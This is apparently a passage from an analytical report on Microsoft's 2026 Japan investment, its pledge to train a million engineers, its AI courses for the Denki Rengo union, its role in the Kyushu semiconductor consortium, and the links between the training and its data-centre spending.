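The companies' interests conflict with the training in one respect. Japanese integrators have traditionally priced projects by the person-month, the work one person does in a month. If GitHub Copilot lets four programmers do the work of five, an integrator that keeps the same rates loses a fifth of its revenue on that project. It can avoid the loss by charging for results or by using the freed programmers to take on more projects, which is attractive when engineers are scarce. Hitachi's president, Tokunaga, told investors in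 June 2026 that AI was the company's greatest opportunity and not a threat, according to the trade news site クラウド Watch. Subcontractors that only supply programmers by the month may see AI as a threat.

### The partners' work with other AI companies

The five companies remain free to work with Microsoft's competitors. In June 2026 Hitachi agreed with OpenAI to use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to understand ageing systems that its customers depend on. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026) reports that Hitachi will also get early access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Codex competes directly with GitHub Copilot, and Hitachi chose it less than three months after Microsoft named the company as a partner for training engineers in Copilot.

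OpenAI is a rival, but Microsoft owns a large stake in it and sells its models through Azure, so Microsoft may profit a little even when a customer prefers Codex. It has no such financial interest if engineers trained on Copilot later build with the Japanese models that the government is now funding.

The Japanese government has committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years to a domestic AI model, which a consortium led by SoftBank will develop, according to Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*. The first year's funding is ¥387.3 billion, and the rest depends on progress. One purpose is to make Japan less reliant on American and Chinese AI. SoftBank's parent company is among OpenAI's largest investors. NEC has a joint project with Anthropic and eight financial institutions, クラウド Watch reported in June.

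Large integrators have always sold products from several suppliers, because their customers want different things and an integrator with only one supplier would lose contracts. This is mostly good for the trainees, since someone who has learned to specify a task for Copilot and check the result can do much the same with Codex. But a million people trained on Microsoft's products won't necessarily go on to use them, because the customer and the integrator choose the cloud, even when the engineer has been trained on Azure.

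### Progress since April 2026

By early December 2026, eight months after the announcement, no count of the engineers and developers trained under the pledge could be found. At a steady pace, the total would by then be about 180,000 if the deadline is the start of 2030, or about 140,000 if it is the end of that year.

A slow start would do little harm. If Microsoft had trained nobody so far, it would have to train about 27,000 people a month to finish by the start of 2030, or just over 20,000 a month to finish by the end of that year. Both rates are only about a fifth higher than those originally needed. The lack of a figure for people trained so far is therefore weak evidence of trouble, since the five companies may still be arranging courses.

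At Microsoft Japan's annual strategy briefing on 3 August, Miki Tsusaka told reporters that the generative AI boom had begun when she became president in February 2023. She said Copilot was only three years old and she hadn't expected the industry to change so much. The boom is less than four years old and the pledge runs for another three to four years, so the courses engineers take in 2029 may have little in common with today's.

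The firmest numbers since April concern companies' use of AI. クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026) reports a late-July blog post in which Microsoft Japan wrote that 87% of the companies in the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, were using AI agents (about 196 companies). In April Microsoft had put the share using Microsoft 365 Copilot at 94%. Both figures count companies, so a firm where one department has tried an agent may count as much as one where everybody uses them. Neither figure measures how many engineers have had any training.

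In the same post, Microsoft Japan argued that the key to getting value from agents is to redesign the organisation around them. If so, a trained engineer will achieve little if their employer changes nothing else, and the five companies' willingness to reorganise their projects could matter as much as how many people they train.

Tsusaka reported on the earlier pledge in her New Year messages, so January 2027 is a likely time for her to give the first count for this one.

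## AI courses for 580,000 members of the electrical workers' union

Denki Rengo's AI courses began when Muneaki Goto, who heads the Japan Reskilling Initiative, put the union in touch with Microsoft. The initiative advises organisations on training their staff. According to Microsoft's profile of the programme, the union's president, Masashi Jimbo, was already worried about what AI would mean for his members.

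The October 2025 pilot was small, partly so that the organisers could adjust the content. Microsoft and the union then signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually states intentions without binding either side. In the English text of the profile, the two "now offer" courses to the union's members, but in the Japanese text they aim to do so, and the union hopes to extend the training to all its affiliates. The Japanese version is probably more accurate, because in August 2026 *人材育成の社会的基盤を考える* (Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, 2026) still described the union as trying to expand the programme beyond the pilot.

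The memorandum doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear who pays for the courses or whether members can take them during working hours. Microsoft signed a broader agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions, which covers both training and workers' say in how AI is designed and introduced. Microsoft and Denki Rengo have published details only about training under their agreement. The Japanese union may prefer to raise the rest with employers rather than Microsoft, since employers decide how its members work.

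Those employers include some of Microsoft's partners in the one-million pledge. In an August 2023 interview with a Denki Rengo official, Rengo's research institute listed the Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC group unions among the federation's members, alongside those of Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Panasonic.

### What members learn

Microsoft has not published a syllabus or the length of the courses. Yasuhiro Mizokami, a member of the union's executive committee and one of the first people to take the training, told Microsoft that he had played with AI out of curiosity but had never had a chance to try it on anything useful. He started by having it summarise meeting notes, and now uses it to develop ideas and to research policy, where the information he needs is scattered across legal amendments and government documents.

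He learned early on that AI's answers aren't always correct. He asks the assistant to show its references and set out the main issues, then checks the sources himself and compares different views before writing.

This is a sensible routine, but it catches false items better than missing ones. Suppose Mizokami asks for recent changes to the law on childcare leave, and the assistant lists four, each with a reference. If one is a proposal that never passed, he will find out when he opens the reference. If the assistant has missed a fifth change, he has no reference to open, so he will notice only if he knows the subject or searches elsewhere. He also said that AI helps him make sure no details are overlooked, but his routine supports that claim least.

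Iwatsuki (2026), in *日本における生成AIの導入後の従業員への影響*, found a similar difference between tasks. He interviewed managers and union officials at two large unionized companies, an information and communications firm (J) and a manufacturer (K). At J, people found AI's errors easier to handle in computer code than in summaries and fact-checking. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, but errors in a summary can be hard to notice because the text may still read smoothly. Checking AI's output is therefore probably the most valuable part of the union's course, and it may also be the hardest to teach in a short one.

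An engineer's training has a different purpose. A union member learns to paste in meeting notes, ask for a list of decisions and check it against what she remembers. An engineer might have to build and maintain the tool that does this for a whole company. The member could learn her part in an afternoon, but the engineer has to know how to program before he starts. Microsoft made the same distinction in the United States, writing in *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026) that its courses for construction workers weren't meant to turn electricians into software engineers.

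But the line between the two is not fixed. At J, employees who aren't engineers now use AI to write and correct some programs. Many of Denki Rengo's members are already engineers and may find a lesson on summarising meetings too basic.

It is also unclear how much of the teaching is new. Microsoft's profile directs readers to AI Skills Navigator, the company's free website for finding courses. If the union's courses are mostly the ones on that site, members could have taken them without any agreement. The union would then contribute encouragement and trust, which could still matter a good deal to someone who would never have looked for a course alone.

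### Does training lead to better pay and safer jobs?

In the Japanese text of the profile, Jimbo argues that AI training improves the quality of people's work, which increases what they produce, and that this in time improves their pay and conditions, so they keep their jobs. The English version leaves out the increase in output.

Iwatsuki's study gives some support to the beginning of the chain. At both companies he studied, employees used AI to write code and come up with ideas, and they moved on to more valuable tasks. However, he used interviews and didn't measure quality. Both companies also trained all their employees, so there was no untrained group for comparison. At J there was concern that people who rely on AI would learn less of the basics, and Iwatsuki concluded that workplaces still need someone who understands a task well enough to teach it.

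People could plausibly produce more if they spend the time they save on other work. Employees at J seem to have done so, since they did not feel that their total hours had fallen. Jimbo hopes the time will also give people a more fulfilling life, but time spent on other work isn't available for that. Denki Rengo would have to bargain for shorter hours if it wanted members to get some of that time back.

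The link between output and pay is weaker. Iwatsuki found no change in pay at J and could not establish whether pay had changed at K. He also describes how AI can make a skill less valuable by letting less skilled people do the same task, so that the ability to do it is no longer scarce. At J, for instance, employees who were bad at coming up with ideas now asked their colleagues for help less often. The skills in the union's courses could lose value in the same way, because if all 580,000 members learn to summarise documents with AI, none of them can use that skill to argue for a raise.

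Members could still gain together if AI makes their companies more profitable and the companies share the money, which depends on bargaining. For the 2026 spring wage talks, Denki Rengo (2026) aimed to raise pay to match the value the industry adds per hour worked. If AI increases that value, the union can ask for higher pay, but employers have to agree.

In an opinion paper for a government panel on labour reform, Jimbo (2023) wrote that companies should decide which skills their workers will need, offer training leave, and then give people work that uses what they have learned. He called it essential for employers to recognise the training and improve workers' pay and conditions. He also doubted that people working full-time plus overtime would give up free time and sleep to study, even if the government spent heavily on supporting them.

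He mentioned none of these conditions in the remarks Microsoft published. Microsoft may have cut them, or he may have thought a promotional article was the wrong place to make demands of employers. But the 2023 argument is better because it explains who has to do what before a course can lead to higher pay.

The last step in Jimbo's argument, from better pay to a safer job, is the hardest to defend as he states it, because a raise by itself makes a worker more expensive to keep. He presumably means that people who produce more are worth more to their employer. That is a good reason for one person to take a course, but it doesn't protect everyone at once. If ten people in an accounts office learn to use AI and eight can then do all the work, the training doesn't determine whether the company moves the other two to a short-staffed department, as large Japanese firms often do, or leaves their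 posts empty when they retire.

More than two years after J gave all its staff ChatGPT, employment there had not changed. This is mildly reassuring, but J is only one company, and METI forecasts a surplus of office workers in 2040.

### Doubts within Japanese labour

In April 2026 Jimbo said that AI literacy "is not a threat to employment". Few people would dispute that, because the worry is about AI itself, not about knowing how to use it. No Japanese union appears to have publicly opposed the Microsoft courses, and the unions at J and K favoured AI because it makes work more efficient. Denki Rengo has a further reason to favour AI. Business Labor Trend (2020), the labour institute's magazine, reported that when the union drew up its industrial policy of July 2019, it noted that its own industry had led the development of AI and related technologies.

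The doubts are mostly about what employers will do with AI. In *金属労協のAI政策*, Aoi (2025) set out the position of the metalworkers' union council, to which Denki Rengo belongs. He warned that AI could replace workers who do mostly clerical tasks and make few important decisions. Many of them are women or non-regular workers (part-time, temporary and agency staff). The council wants the government to ban the use of AI to monitor workers or obstruct unions. It also wants employers to disclose how their AI systems for personnel decisions work, and to negotiate over those systems. Aoi complained that the government's main expert panels on AI had no members from the unions. The council supports wider use of AI, and its concerns don't contradict the case for training, but learning to check an assistant's answers doesn't protect members from being monitored by their employers.

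Denki Rengo belongs to the national confederation Rengo, whose president, Tomoko Yoshino, submitted *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」に対する意見書* (2026) to a government council on growth three weeks before Microsoft's announcement. She wrote that non-regular workers need particular help with the time and cost of training, and that new skills should count towards pay and careers. She also argued that data sovereignty requires Japan to adopt domestic cloud services, and not only foreign ones with data centres in the country. She did not mention Microsoft, but one of Rengo's largest affiliates was about to announce a national training programme with an American cloud company, so the two organisations' priorities differ somewhat.

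At J, the union worried that AI would divide employees by skill and that not everyone could adapt easily. It agreed with management that all staff should be offered training, but the two sides never negotiated over whether to introduce generative AI, because it wasn't affecting jobs or pay. Business Labor Trend (2021) reported on a labour ministry panel which found that about 30% of surveyed firms had adopted AI or similar technology in the previous five years, and only about half of those had consulted their workers. Some of the firms that hadn't consulted said there was no need, since adoption was a management decision. Around 90% of the firms that had consulted reported benefits, such as a smoother introduction.

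AI may also make parts of the courses outdated. The economist Yanagawa (2026) pointed out in a May 2026 lecture to Rengo's research institute that AI agents can now automate office work, and he argued that society should decide how far to use them. An agent that writes up every meeting without being asked would make Mizokami's first exercise unnecessary. Someone would still have to check the write-up, so the training in checking results should stay useful for longer.

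### How many members have taken part

Neither Microsoft nor Denki Rengo has published how many people were in the pilot or how many of the 580,000 members with access to the courses have taken one since.

Denki Rengo opened an earlier training academy in October 2003, which let members take courses at 14 large electronics and IT companies. It added career advice by telephone a year later and closed the academy in 2012. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training has examined why it closed, using a 2011 survey in which 333 of the federation's 594 local unions gave usable answers. Of these, 84.1% thought it at least somewhat necessary to support members' careers, but only 8.4% had encouraged members to take the companies' courses.

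| Reason for not promoting the courses | Share of unions |
|---|---|
| Members wouldn't use them because of the cost or time | 31.3% |
| The employer's own training was enough | 26.3% |
| The union didn't know what courses there were | 24.7% |
| The union didn't know that Denki Rengo offered them | 22.4% |

A quarter of unions with at least 5,000 members promoted the courses, compared with 2.2% of those with fewer than 100. A three-day technical course could cost more than ¥100,000. Most of the teaching was around Tokyo, so a member at a small company in the provinces might also have had to pay for travel and use holiday days.

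These are percentages of unions, not members, so they can't be used to predict how many people will take the AI courses. The new programme should also attract participants more easily, because people in most jobs can use an AI assistant, whereas a course designed for Hitachi's engineers was of little use to someone at another firm. Online lessons would remove the need to travel, but members would still have to find time for them. Members whose employers forbid AI tools or restrict what data they may enter will also struggle to use what they learn.

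Singapore's unions have done more about these problems. Their national federation, NTUC, refunds members who finish an approved AI course up to half the price of a subscription to an AI tool. The government covers part of employees' wages while they are away on certain courses. NTUC also promotes committees in which managers and workers plan training together, and had helped set up more than 3,800 of them by May 2026. A company that wants a grant for a project planned this way must offer the workers involved a raise, a skills allowance or a career development plan. Some workers may therefore get no extra money, but employers must at least promise them something in return for the training. Singapore can do this because the state pays for much of it, while Denki Rengo had to run its academy on its own limited resources.

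The only firm number Microsoft (2026) gave for its work with building trades unions in the United States was 1,500 instructors trained, though it also planned to make AI courses accessible to "millions" of workers. For Denki Rengo, it has published only the number of members who could have access to courses. If one member in ten took a course, the programme would reach 58,000 people, which is a substantial number for a union to train.

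## Training for the Kyushu chip industry, researchers and teachers

On 4 March 2026, a month before the announcement in Tokyo, Microsoft Japan joined the Kyushu Semiconductor Human Resource Development Consortium. The consortium, a group of companies, schools and public bodies, tries to find workers for the chip industry on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's four main islands. In April, Microsoft said it would expand CyberSmart AI, its free security course, through the consortium.

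Factories on Kyushu made ¥1.31 trillion of integrated circuits in 2024, or 48.6% of Japan's total by value, according to the consortium secretariat's *事務局報告* (2025). About 1,000 companies on the island are part of the supply chain. Sony's factories there make image sensors, the chips that turn light into pictures in phone cameras, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC has a subsidiary, JASM, in Kumamoto. Companies announced 231 chip-related investments worth about ¥5.8 trillion in Kyushu's seven prefectures between April 2021 and February 2026, according to the secretariat's *事務局説明資料* (2026).

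With so much of the industry in one place, trouble at a few plants could delay car and electronics makers all over Japan. Such trouble can start with something as small as setting up one new tool, which is how a computer virus got into TSMC's systems in August 2018 and stopped machines at several of its plants in Taiwan.

### What the consortium does

METI's Kyushu bureau set up the consortium in March 2022 with 45 members, and it had 166 by March 2026. Microsoft joined the consortium's working groups on workers and the supply chain.

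The consortium spends much of its effort on persuading people to consider the chip industry. In the year to March 2026, its guest lectures reached 2,702 people at universities, technical colleges and high schools, according to 九州半導体人材育成等コンソーシアム's *2025年度 人材育成WG活動 報告* (2026). One event for a whole school and its parents drew 840 people. The consortium also took 47 teachers and other education staff around chip factories, but cancelled a fifth visit because too few people signed up.

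It held two events where students and teachers toured a plant and talked to employees. Of the 68 who came, 59 left with a better impression of the industry, but only 12 students said they now wanted a job in it.

A 2023 survey by the consortium found that Kyushu produces about 26,500 science and engineering graduates a year. Fewer than 1,300 of them join chip companies on the island, and about 1,100 join chip companies elsewhere in Japan. If local firms could attract half of those 1,100, they would roughly fill their 2024 recruitment shortfall.

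### How many workers are missing

The Kyushu Economic Research Center surveyed the region's chip companies for the consortium. It estimated in *人材需給ギャップ調査結果報告* (2026) that the companies planned to hire 3,650 people in the 2024 fiscal year and hired about 3,100.

| Period | Planned hires a year | Estimated gap a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 3,650 | 550 too few |
| 2025–2027 | 2,900 | About 200 more than needed |
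| 2028–2034 | 3,300 | About 300 too few |

The forecast shortage eases from 2025 to 2027 because companies have finished hiring for their new plants, and the forecast assumes they can keep recruiting at the 2024 rate. The centre warned that the problem is not over, since firms with sales below ¥50 billion are likely to remain short of workers throughout.

These numbers are rough because only 182 of 917 companies answered, and the centre scaled their answers up to the whole region. In 2022, 九州経済産業局, METI's Kyushu bureau, forecast a shortage of around 1,000 people a year, roughly twice what the companies later reported for 2024. There is still a shortage, though its size is uncertain. In the new survey, 54% of firms said they were short of people, down from 76% in 2022.

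The survey doesn't show whether chip makers lack the people CyberSmart AI would train, because it had no category for IT or security staff. In 2024 the companies were short of 211 production engineers, who keep a manufacturing process running well, and 168 people in research and development. From 2028 the largest gap by occupation is for machine operators.

### Microsoft as a member

Microsoft called itself "the first major international technology company to join the consortium", which is hard to accept given the membership list. The list includes IBM Japan's research laboratory in Tokyo, the American chip-design software company Synopsys and the American equipment maker Lam Research, none of which is among the 11 members that joined after the October 2025 meeting. Microsoft may have meant a company that sells cloud services and AI to the general market. But IBM sells both, so the claim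 would then be true only if membership by IBM Japan's laboratory doesn't count as membership by IBM.

Membership alone also doesn't commit a company to much. The other new members include an advertising agency and an insurance broker. Unlike most members, though, Microsoft sees attacks on customers around the world and already has a course about them. Kazutoshi Hokoya, deputy director of the consortium's secretariat, welcomed Microsoft's education and cybersecurity work and described the membership as "a starting point" for wider collaboration, which suggests the two sides still had to work out most of the details.

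The consortium's training group presented its plan for the 2026 fiscal year two weeks after Microsoft joined. The plan covers more lectures, factory visits and a new programme for schoolchildren and their parents, but has no item on AI or security training. The supply-chain group already runs cybersecurity seminars, so CyberSmart AI probably fits better there.

Fukuoka Now reports in *Kyushu and US Collaborate on Cybersecurity Enhancement* that companies and universities in Kyushu had already agreed to work with the US consulate in Fukuoka on expert exchanges and shared security tools, so Microsoft wouldn't be the region's only source of outside help with security.

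### What CyberSmart AI teaches

Microsoft launched CyberSmart AI in March 2025 for government agencies, critical infrastructure operators, public organisations and companies. It covers threat intelligence, threat hunting, analysis of state-backed attackers, and how attackers and defenders use AI.

Suppose a firm in Kumamoto maintains vacuum pumps for a chip plant and can log in to the plant's network from its own office. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods. The firm's IT manager might learn from it that one group uses stolen passwords to get into small suppliers' systems at night. Threat hunting means searching for an intruder who hasn't set off any alarm. To do this, she would check several months of logins for any at 3 a.m. from a country where the firm has no staff. If she found one, she would disable the account and warn the plant.

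State-backed groups make this kind of search worthwhile, because spies seeking chip designs have good reason to stay hidden for months, while criminals who want a ransom eventually have to demand it. AI can write the search and summarise the results. Microsoft sells an assistant for such work, Security Copilot, but hasn't said whether the course uses it.

All this assumes that the firm keeps its login records and gives someone time to read them. Of the 182 companies in the Kyushu survey, 55 had fewer than 50 employees, and a firm of that size rarely has a security specialist. Such a firm would gain more from learning to install updates, keep backups and require a second step at login. Microsoft hasn't published a syllabus for Kyushu, so it is unclear whether the course there will start with these basics. It also hasn't said how many people have taken CyberSmart AI anywhere in Japan.

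### Active cyber defence

Microsoft said at the launch the course "strongly supports" the government's training of people for active cyber defence, Japan's policy of trying to stop serious cyberattacks before they do damage. The course followed from a security collaboration that Microsoft and the government announced in April 2024.

Parliament passed the main legislation in May 2025, two months after the course began. It requires operators of important infrastructure, such as power companies and railways, to report intrusions. It also lets the government analyse some internet traffic crossing Japan's borders, and allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to break into and disable servers behind a serious attack.

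CyberSmart AI is mainly useful for reporting intrusions, since a power company can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. Microsoft lists nothing about disabling other people's servers, and the law doesn't give private companies the power to do so. Chip making wasn't among the sectors required to report when the law passed, so for most of Kyushu's chip companies the course is a way to protect themselves and their customers, and is less closely tied to the national policy than it is for a railway.

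### Chip-making skills

CyberSmart AI doesn't teach chipmaking, so people in Kyushu who want to learn it have to take other courses. Some of the local ones are also free.

In March 2026, Fukuoka Prefecture offered employees of small and medium-sized firms 80 places on a three-day semiconductor course (*福岡県半導体中核人材育成講座のご案内*, 2026). The Kyushu Institute of Technology taught it over a live link to its clean room, the dust-free space where chips are made. On the first day, participants followed lithography, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, and etching, which removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. The second day began with ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. On the third afternoon, participants measured the electrical properties of a finished trial device.

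Three days is too short to train a production engineer, but this course at least covers the kind of job that the companies say they can't fill. Microsoft's training could help with that shortage only indirectly. A production engineer who uses AI to sort thousands of sensor readings may find the cause of a defect in an hour instead of a day, and a plant whose engineers work this way might need fewer of them. Microsoft wants the region's workers to "adopt AI responsibly", but the subjects it has published for CyberSmart AI are about security.

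### Grants and fellowships for researchers

The research programmes are small, and Microsoft has described them only briefly. The $1 million in grants will help researchers in Japan use AI for large-scale analysis and simulation. Microsoft said many of them lack the computing power for this.

Microsoft's $1 million is about ¥160 million. Japan's education ministry has its own scheme for AI in science, which will support roughly 1,000 projects with up to ¥5 million each, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. At ¥5 million each, Microsoft's money would pay for 32 projects. The grants may help the researchers who receive them, but they can't do much about a national shortage of computing power. Microsoft hasn't said how many grants it will make, or whether it will pay in cash or Azure credit.

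In *「AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針」の推進状況について* (2026), the ministry lists the need for more advanced AI researchers and more shared computing among Japan's challenges. It aims to cut research and development times in important fields to a tenth by the 2030 fiscal year.

Microsoft's fellowship is closer to the first of these needs. It will give future research leaders hands-on AI training and contact with scientists abroad. Microsoft hasn't announced how many fellows there will be or how long the fellowship will last. Researchers based in Japan can also apply for the worldwide Microsoft Research Fellowship, and it isn't clear whether the Japanese one will be separate.

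### Teachers and nonprofits

Microsoft described its two remaining programmes in a single sentence in April. Microsoft Elevate for Educators offers teachers "AI skills and resources", and Microsoft Elevate for Changemakers offers the same to nonprofit organisations. Microsoft has not published the number of places on either programme.

Microsoft developed mirAI for Japan, an AI course for teachers, with the Japanese nonprofit CLACK. The course may be part of Elevate for Educators, though Microsoft's *OPENING DOORS*, a 2026 profile of participant Michiko Kaneko, doesn't connect the two. Kaneko has taught electrical engineering in Okinawa for 24 years. Some of her students were using AI before she was, and she worried that they would let it do their thinking.

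Kaneko's students learn much of what they know by doing a project and then writing about what went right and wrong. A chatbot can write that reflection in seconds, but the student learns nothing from it. After the course, Kaneko began teaching the general idea to the whole class and then letting students continue at their own pace, asking AI for a hint when they were stuck. She also uses AI to write questions that test the same idea from several angles. Quite a few of her colleagues, many of them sceptical at first, started using AI too.

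The profile describes a student who spoke fluently but could hardly write a sentence, and who one day handed his teacher some of the best writing in the class after using AI to organise his ideas. He had discovered this use of AI himself and shown it to her, so the story is evidence for the technology but not for the course.

Kaneko's account is believable, partly because she is frank about what remains difficult. Some students lack a good device or a reliable internet connection, and teachers are still working out how to set tasks that a chatbot can't do for students. But she is one teacher, whom Microsoft and CLACK chose for a promotional profile. Neither organization has published how many teachers have taken the course or whether those teachers' students learn more.

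## The $10 billion infrastructure spending and how the training ties to it

Most of the $10 billion will almost certainly pay for data centres and the machines inside them, although Microsoft hasn't published a breakdown. The company plans to expand its own data centres in Japan and to let Azure customers use GPUs owned by SoftBank and Sakura Internet. It hasn't named any sites or given the number of chips, so it is hard to say how much computing capacity Japan will get for the money.

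In July 2026, Sakura's board approved about ¥26 billion for servers with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and related equipment, according to Jiemian's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施，引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026). Microsoft's ¥1.6 trillion would pay for about 60 orders of that size, but Microsoft also needs buildings, cooling and power connections.

Sakura is buying those servers for its own AI services. It is unclear whether Microsoft will spend any of the $10 billion on helping Sakura or SoftBank buy GPUs, or on renting the ones they have.

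### Comparison with the $2.9 billion of 2024

Microsoft's new $10 billion package is 3.4 times the size of its earlier $2.9 billion one, but it covers four years instead of two. Microsoft planned the $2.9 billion for 2024 and 2025, or about $1.45 billion a year. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2029, the $10 billion is $2.5 billion a year, about 1.7 times as much. Microsoft's A$25 billion for Australia is well over US$10 billion, though Australia has less than a quarter of Japan's population.

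The two Japanese totals may not cover the same things. The $2.9 billion was for infrastructure alone, whereas Microsoft says the $10 billion also covers talent. Some of the increase could therefore come from including costs that the earlier total left out, though probably not much, because training is cheap compared with data centres.

The earlier spending also gives an idea of how long new capacity takes to arrive. In its March 2025 update, Microsoft said it would offer more advanced Nvidia GPUs in Japan from mid-April 2025, a year after it announced the investment. At the same pace, customers would get the first GPUs from the new package in spring 2027.

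### Is there a budget for the training?

Kim wrote that the investment "includes" the training of one million engineers and developers. This is a fair reading of Microsoft's announcement, which lists the training among the investment's commitments. But Microsoft did not divide the $10 billion between the investment's three pillars or say how much the training would cost. The money for it might even come from another budget, such as Microsoft Elevate's.

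By a rough estimate, the training would cost little compared with the $10 billion package. Giving every trainee a two-day workshop would take about 200 instructors. At $150,000 a year each, including rooms and travel, they would cost about $140 million by the end of 2030, or 1.4% of the package. Online lessons would cost less. The total would be far higher if Microsoft paid employers for the time their staff spend in class, but there is no sign that it will.

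Microsoft could therefore spend nearly all of the $10 billion without training anybody, or train a million people and fall well short on data centres, so evidence that it has kept one promise won't show that it has kept the other.

### A customer's job on Sakura's GPUs

Suppose a company in Hiroshima makes robot arms and wants to train an AI model to spot badly fitted parts. It has two years of video from its customers' factories, but its contracts forbid it to send the video abroad. Microsoft Japan and Sakura had this kind of customer in mind in their joint press release of 3 April 2026.

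Under their plan, the company's engineer would sign in to Azure as usual and set up the training job there, and the job would run on Sakura's GPUs in Japan. Over several days, the GPUs would process the video and adjust the model until it could distinguish good parts from bad ones. The finished model would also stay in Japan. The engineer would then use Azure to build the application for factory inspectors, decide who may open it, and monitor how it runs.

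Sakura would do the heavy computing, and Microsoft would supply the software around it. Engineers would benefit because they wouldn't have to learn a second cloud or move their other systems. Jiji Press described the aim as letting Azure users in Japan "complete their data processing" on the partners' machines.

The press release leaves out details that would matter to her, including who would hold the encryption keys and whether records of her activity, such as file names and log-in times, would also stay in Japan. Even without the video, an outsider could learn a good deal about the business from a list of files named after customers and factories.

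### What SoftBank and Sakura have committed to

In Microsoft's announcement, SoftBank's Junichi Miyakawa said customers "will be able to" use his company's computing platform from within Azure. Sakura's Kunihiro Tanaka said only that the two companies were "exploring the potential" to offer such a service.

Sakura Internet was even more cautious. It told shareholders that day, in *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026), that it had "commenced consideration" of joint development with Microsoft. The Japanese version adds that nothing concrete had been decided. Microsoft wrote more firmly that domestic providers "will offer" the GPUs through Azure. Sakura had good reason to avoid overstating the plan, because it is much smaller than SoftBank and a deal with Microsoft could move its share price a lot.

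It is not clear how far the Azure service has progressed since April. Both partners have meanwhile expanded the services they sell directly to customers.

By December 2025, SoftBank's platform already had 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and was due to grow to more than 4,000, according to its subsidiary SB Intuitions (2025). SoftBank (2025) planned to use this capacity within its own group and rent it to Japanese companies and research institutions. In May 2026 it announced a GPU cloud in its Japanese data centres, starting with a trial version before a full launch planned for October, according to w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026).

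SoftBank also competes with Microsoft for customers worried about data sovereignty. Thirteen days after Microsoft's announcement, SoftBank (2026) said it would offer companies and local governments AI services that run SB Intuitions' Japanese language model, Sarashina, on a cloud in SoftBank's data centres. The cloud uses technology from Oracle, another American company.

In October, Sakura launched a service that runs customers' own AI models on its GPUs (Telecompaper, *Sakura Internet launches dedicated generative AI platform for enterprises*). In November, it agreed with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to explore AI infrastructure under Japanese control (Telecompaper, *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries partners Sakura Internet on sovereign AI infrastructure*). Microsoft had listed Mitsubishi Heavy in March 2025 among the manufacturers adopting its AI.

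For both companies, Azure would be one more way to sell GPU time. If the Azure service were late or never launched, the robot maker could still rent the same kind of GPUs from either company, but its engineer would have to connect the GPUs to her Azure systems herself.

### Links between the training and the infrastructure

Microsoft announced the training and the data centres together. Some of the connections between them are on record, while others are guesses about the company's motives.

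| Link | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The courses teach products that run on the new capacity | Azure and Microsoft Foundry are in the curriculum | Microsoft chose the subjects to fill its data centres |
| SoftBank takes part in both | Microsoft named it as a training partner and a GPU supplier | SoftBank will teach people to use its own GPUs through Azure |
| Trained engineers create demand for the capacity | Nothing specific to Japan | The whole link |
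| The training helps to win official support | A senior politician praised the infrastructure and the "human capital" | The training affected a government decision |

The curriculum is the strongest link between the training and the infrastructure spending. An engineer who learns to build applications in Foundry is learning to use computers rented from Microsoft, because Foundry runs on Azure. Cloud suppliers usually teach their own services, so this needn't reflect a hidden purpose.

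SoftBank is involved in both the training and the GPU service, but this may be only weak evidence that the two are linked. Sakura has no announced part in the training, and the other four training partners have none in the GPU service. If Microsoft had designed the two programmes as one, it would probably have asked Sakura to help train people to use the GPUs Sakura supplies.

For the training to bring in as much money as the whole $10 billion package costs, each of the million trainees would have to lead, on average, to $10,000 of spending on Azure that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose an engineer moves a parts-ordering system to Azure and her employer pays ¥50,000 a month to run it. That is about $3,750 a year, so the spending would reach $10,000 in less than three years. But many trainees will never move anything to Azure, and some of those who do would have done so without the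 training.

Microsoft doesn't need the training to fill its data centres. Brad Smith presented the investment as a way "to meet the country's growing demand for cloud and AI services", and Fuji Chimera forecasts that Japanese spending on public cloud services will rise by more than half in five years. But the training is cheap enough to make commercial sense anyway, whether or not Microsoft has ever given that as a reason. It costs about $140 a person, so Microsoft would recover the cost in revenue if one trainee in 70 brought in $10,000 of new business.

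There is less evidence that the training helps to win official support. Microsoft wrote that each commitment "maps directly to Japan's growth and economic security priorities", so it designed, or at least described, the package with the government in mind. Of the two politicians Microsoft quoted, Hirai mentioned the training, but Takaichi, who had more power to help, did not. No permit, subsidy or contract is known to have depended on the training.

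### Could the training make Japan more dependent on Microsoft?

The link between training and demand is also a reason to object to the pledge. A company planning a new system tends to choose the cloud its engineers know. Leaving that cloud later means rewriting parts of the system, moving the data and retraining the staff. Each new system adds to the cost of leaving and gives the supplier more power to raise prices. Training a million engineers on Azure could make companies across Japan dependent on Microsoft sooner.

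Japanese officials worry about dependence in general. In June 2026 the digital minister warned that Japan could end up as an "AI colony" if it didn't press ahead with AI development (AsiaOne, *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*, 2026). The warning was an argument for developing more AI, so supporters of the Microsoft package could use it as easily as opponents.

The objection is weaker for some trainees than for others. An engineer who has only used Amazon's cloud becomes less dependent on one supplier when she learns Azure, and her employer gains some bargaining power with Amazon, though Japan would still rely on American companies. If her employer already runs everything on Microsoft products, an Azure course does not reduce that dependence, but what she learns about Git or checking an AI assistant's code would be useful elsewhere.

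### The deficit in digital services

Japan pays foreign companies far more for digital services than it earns from selling its own. Its digital deficit reached a record ¥6.65 trillion in 2024, more than triple the 2014 figure, according to The Japan Times (2025), citing a Finance Ministry report. The total covers cloud fees, online advertising, and payments for music and video.

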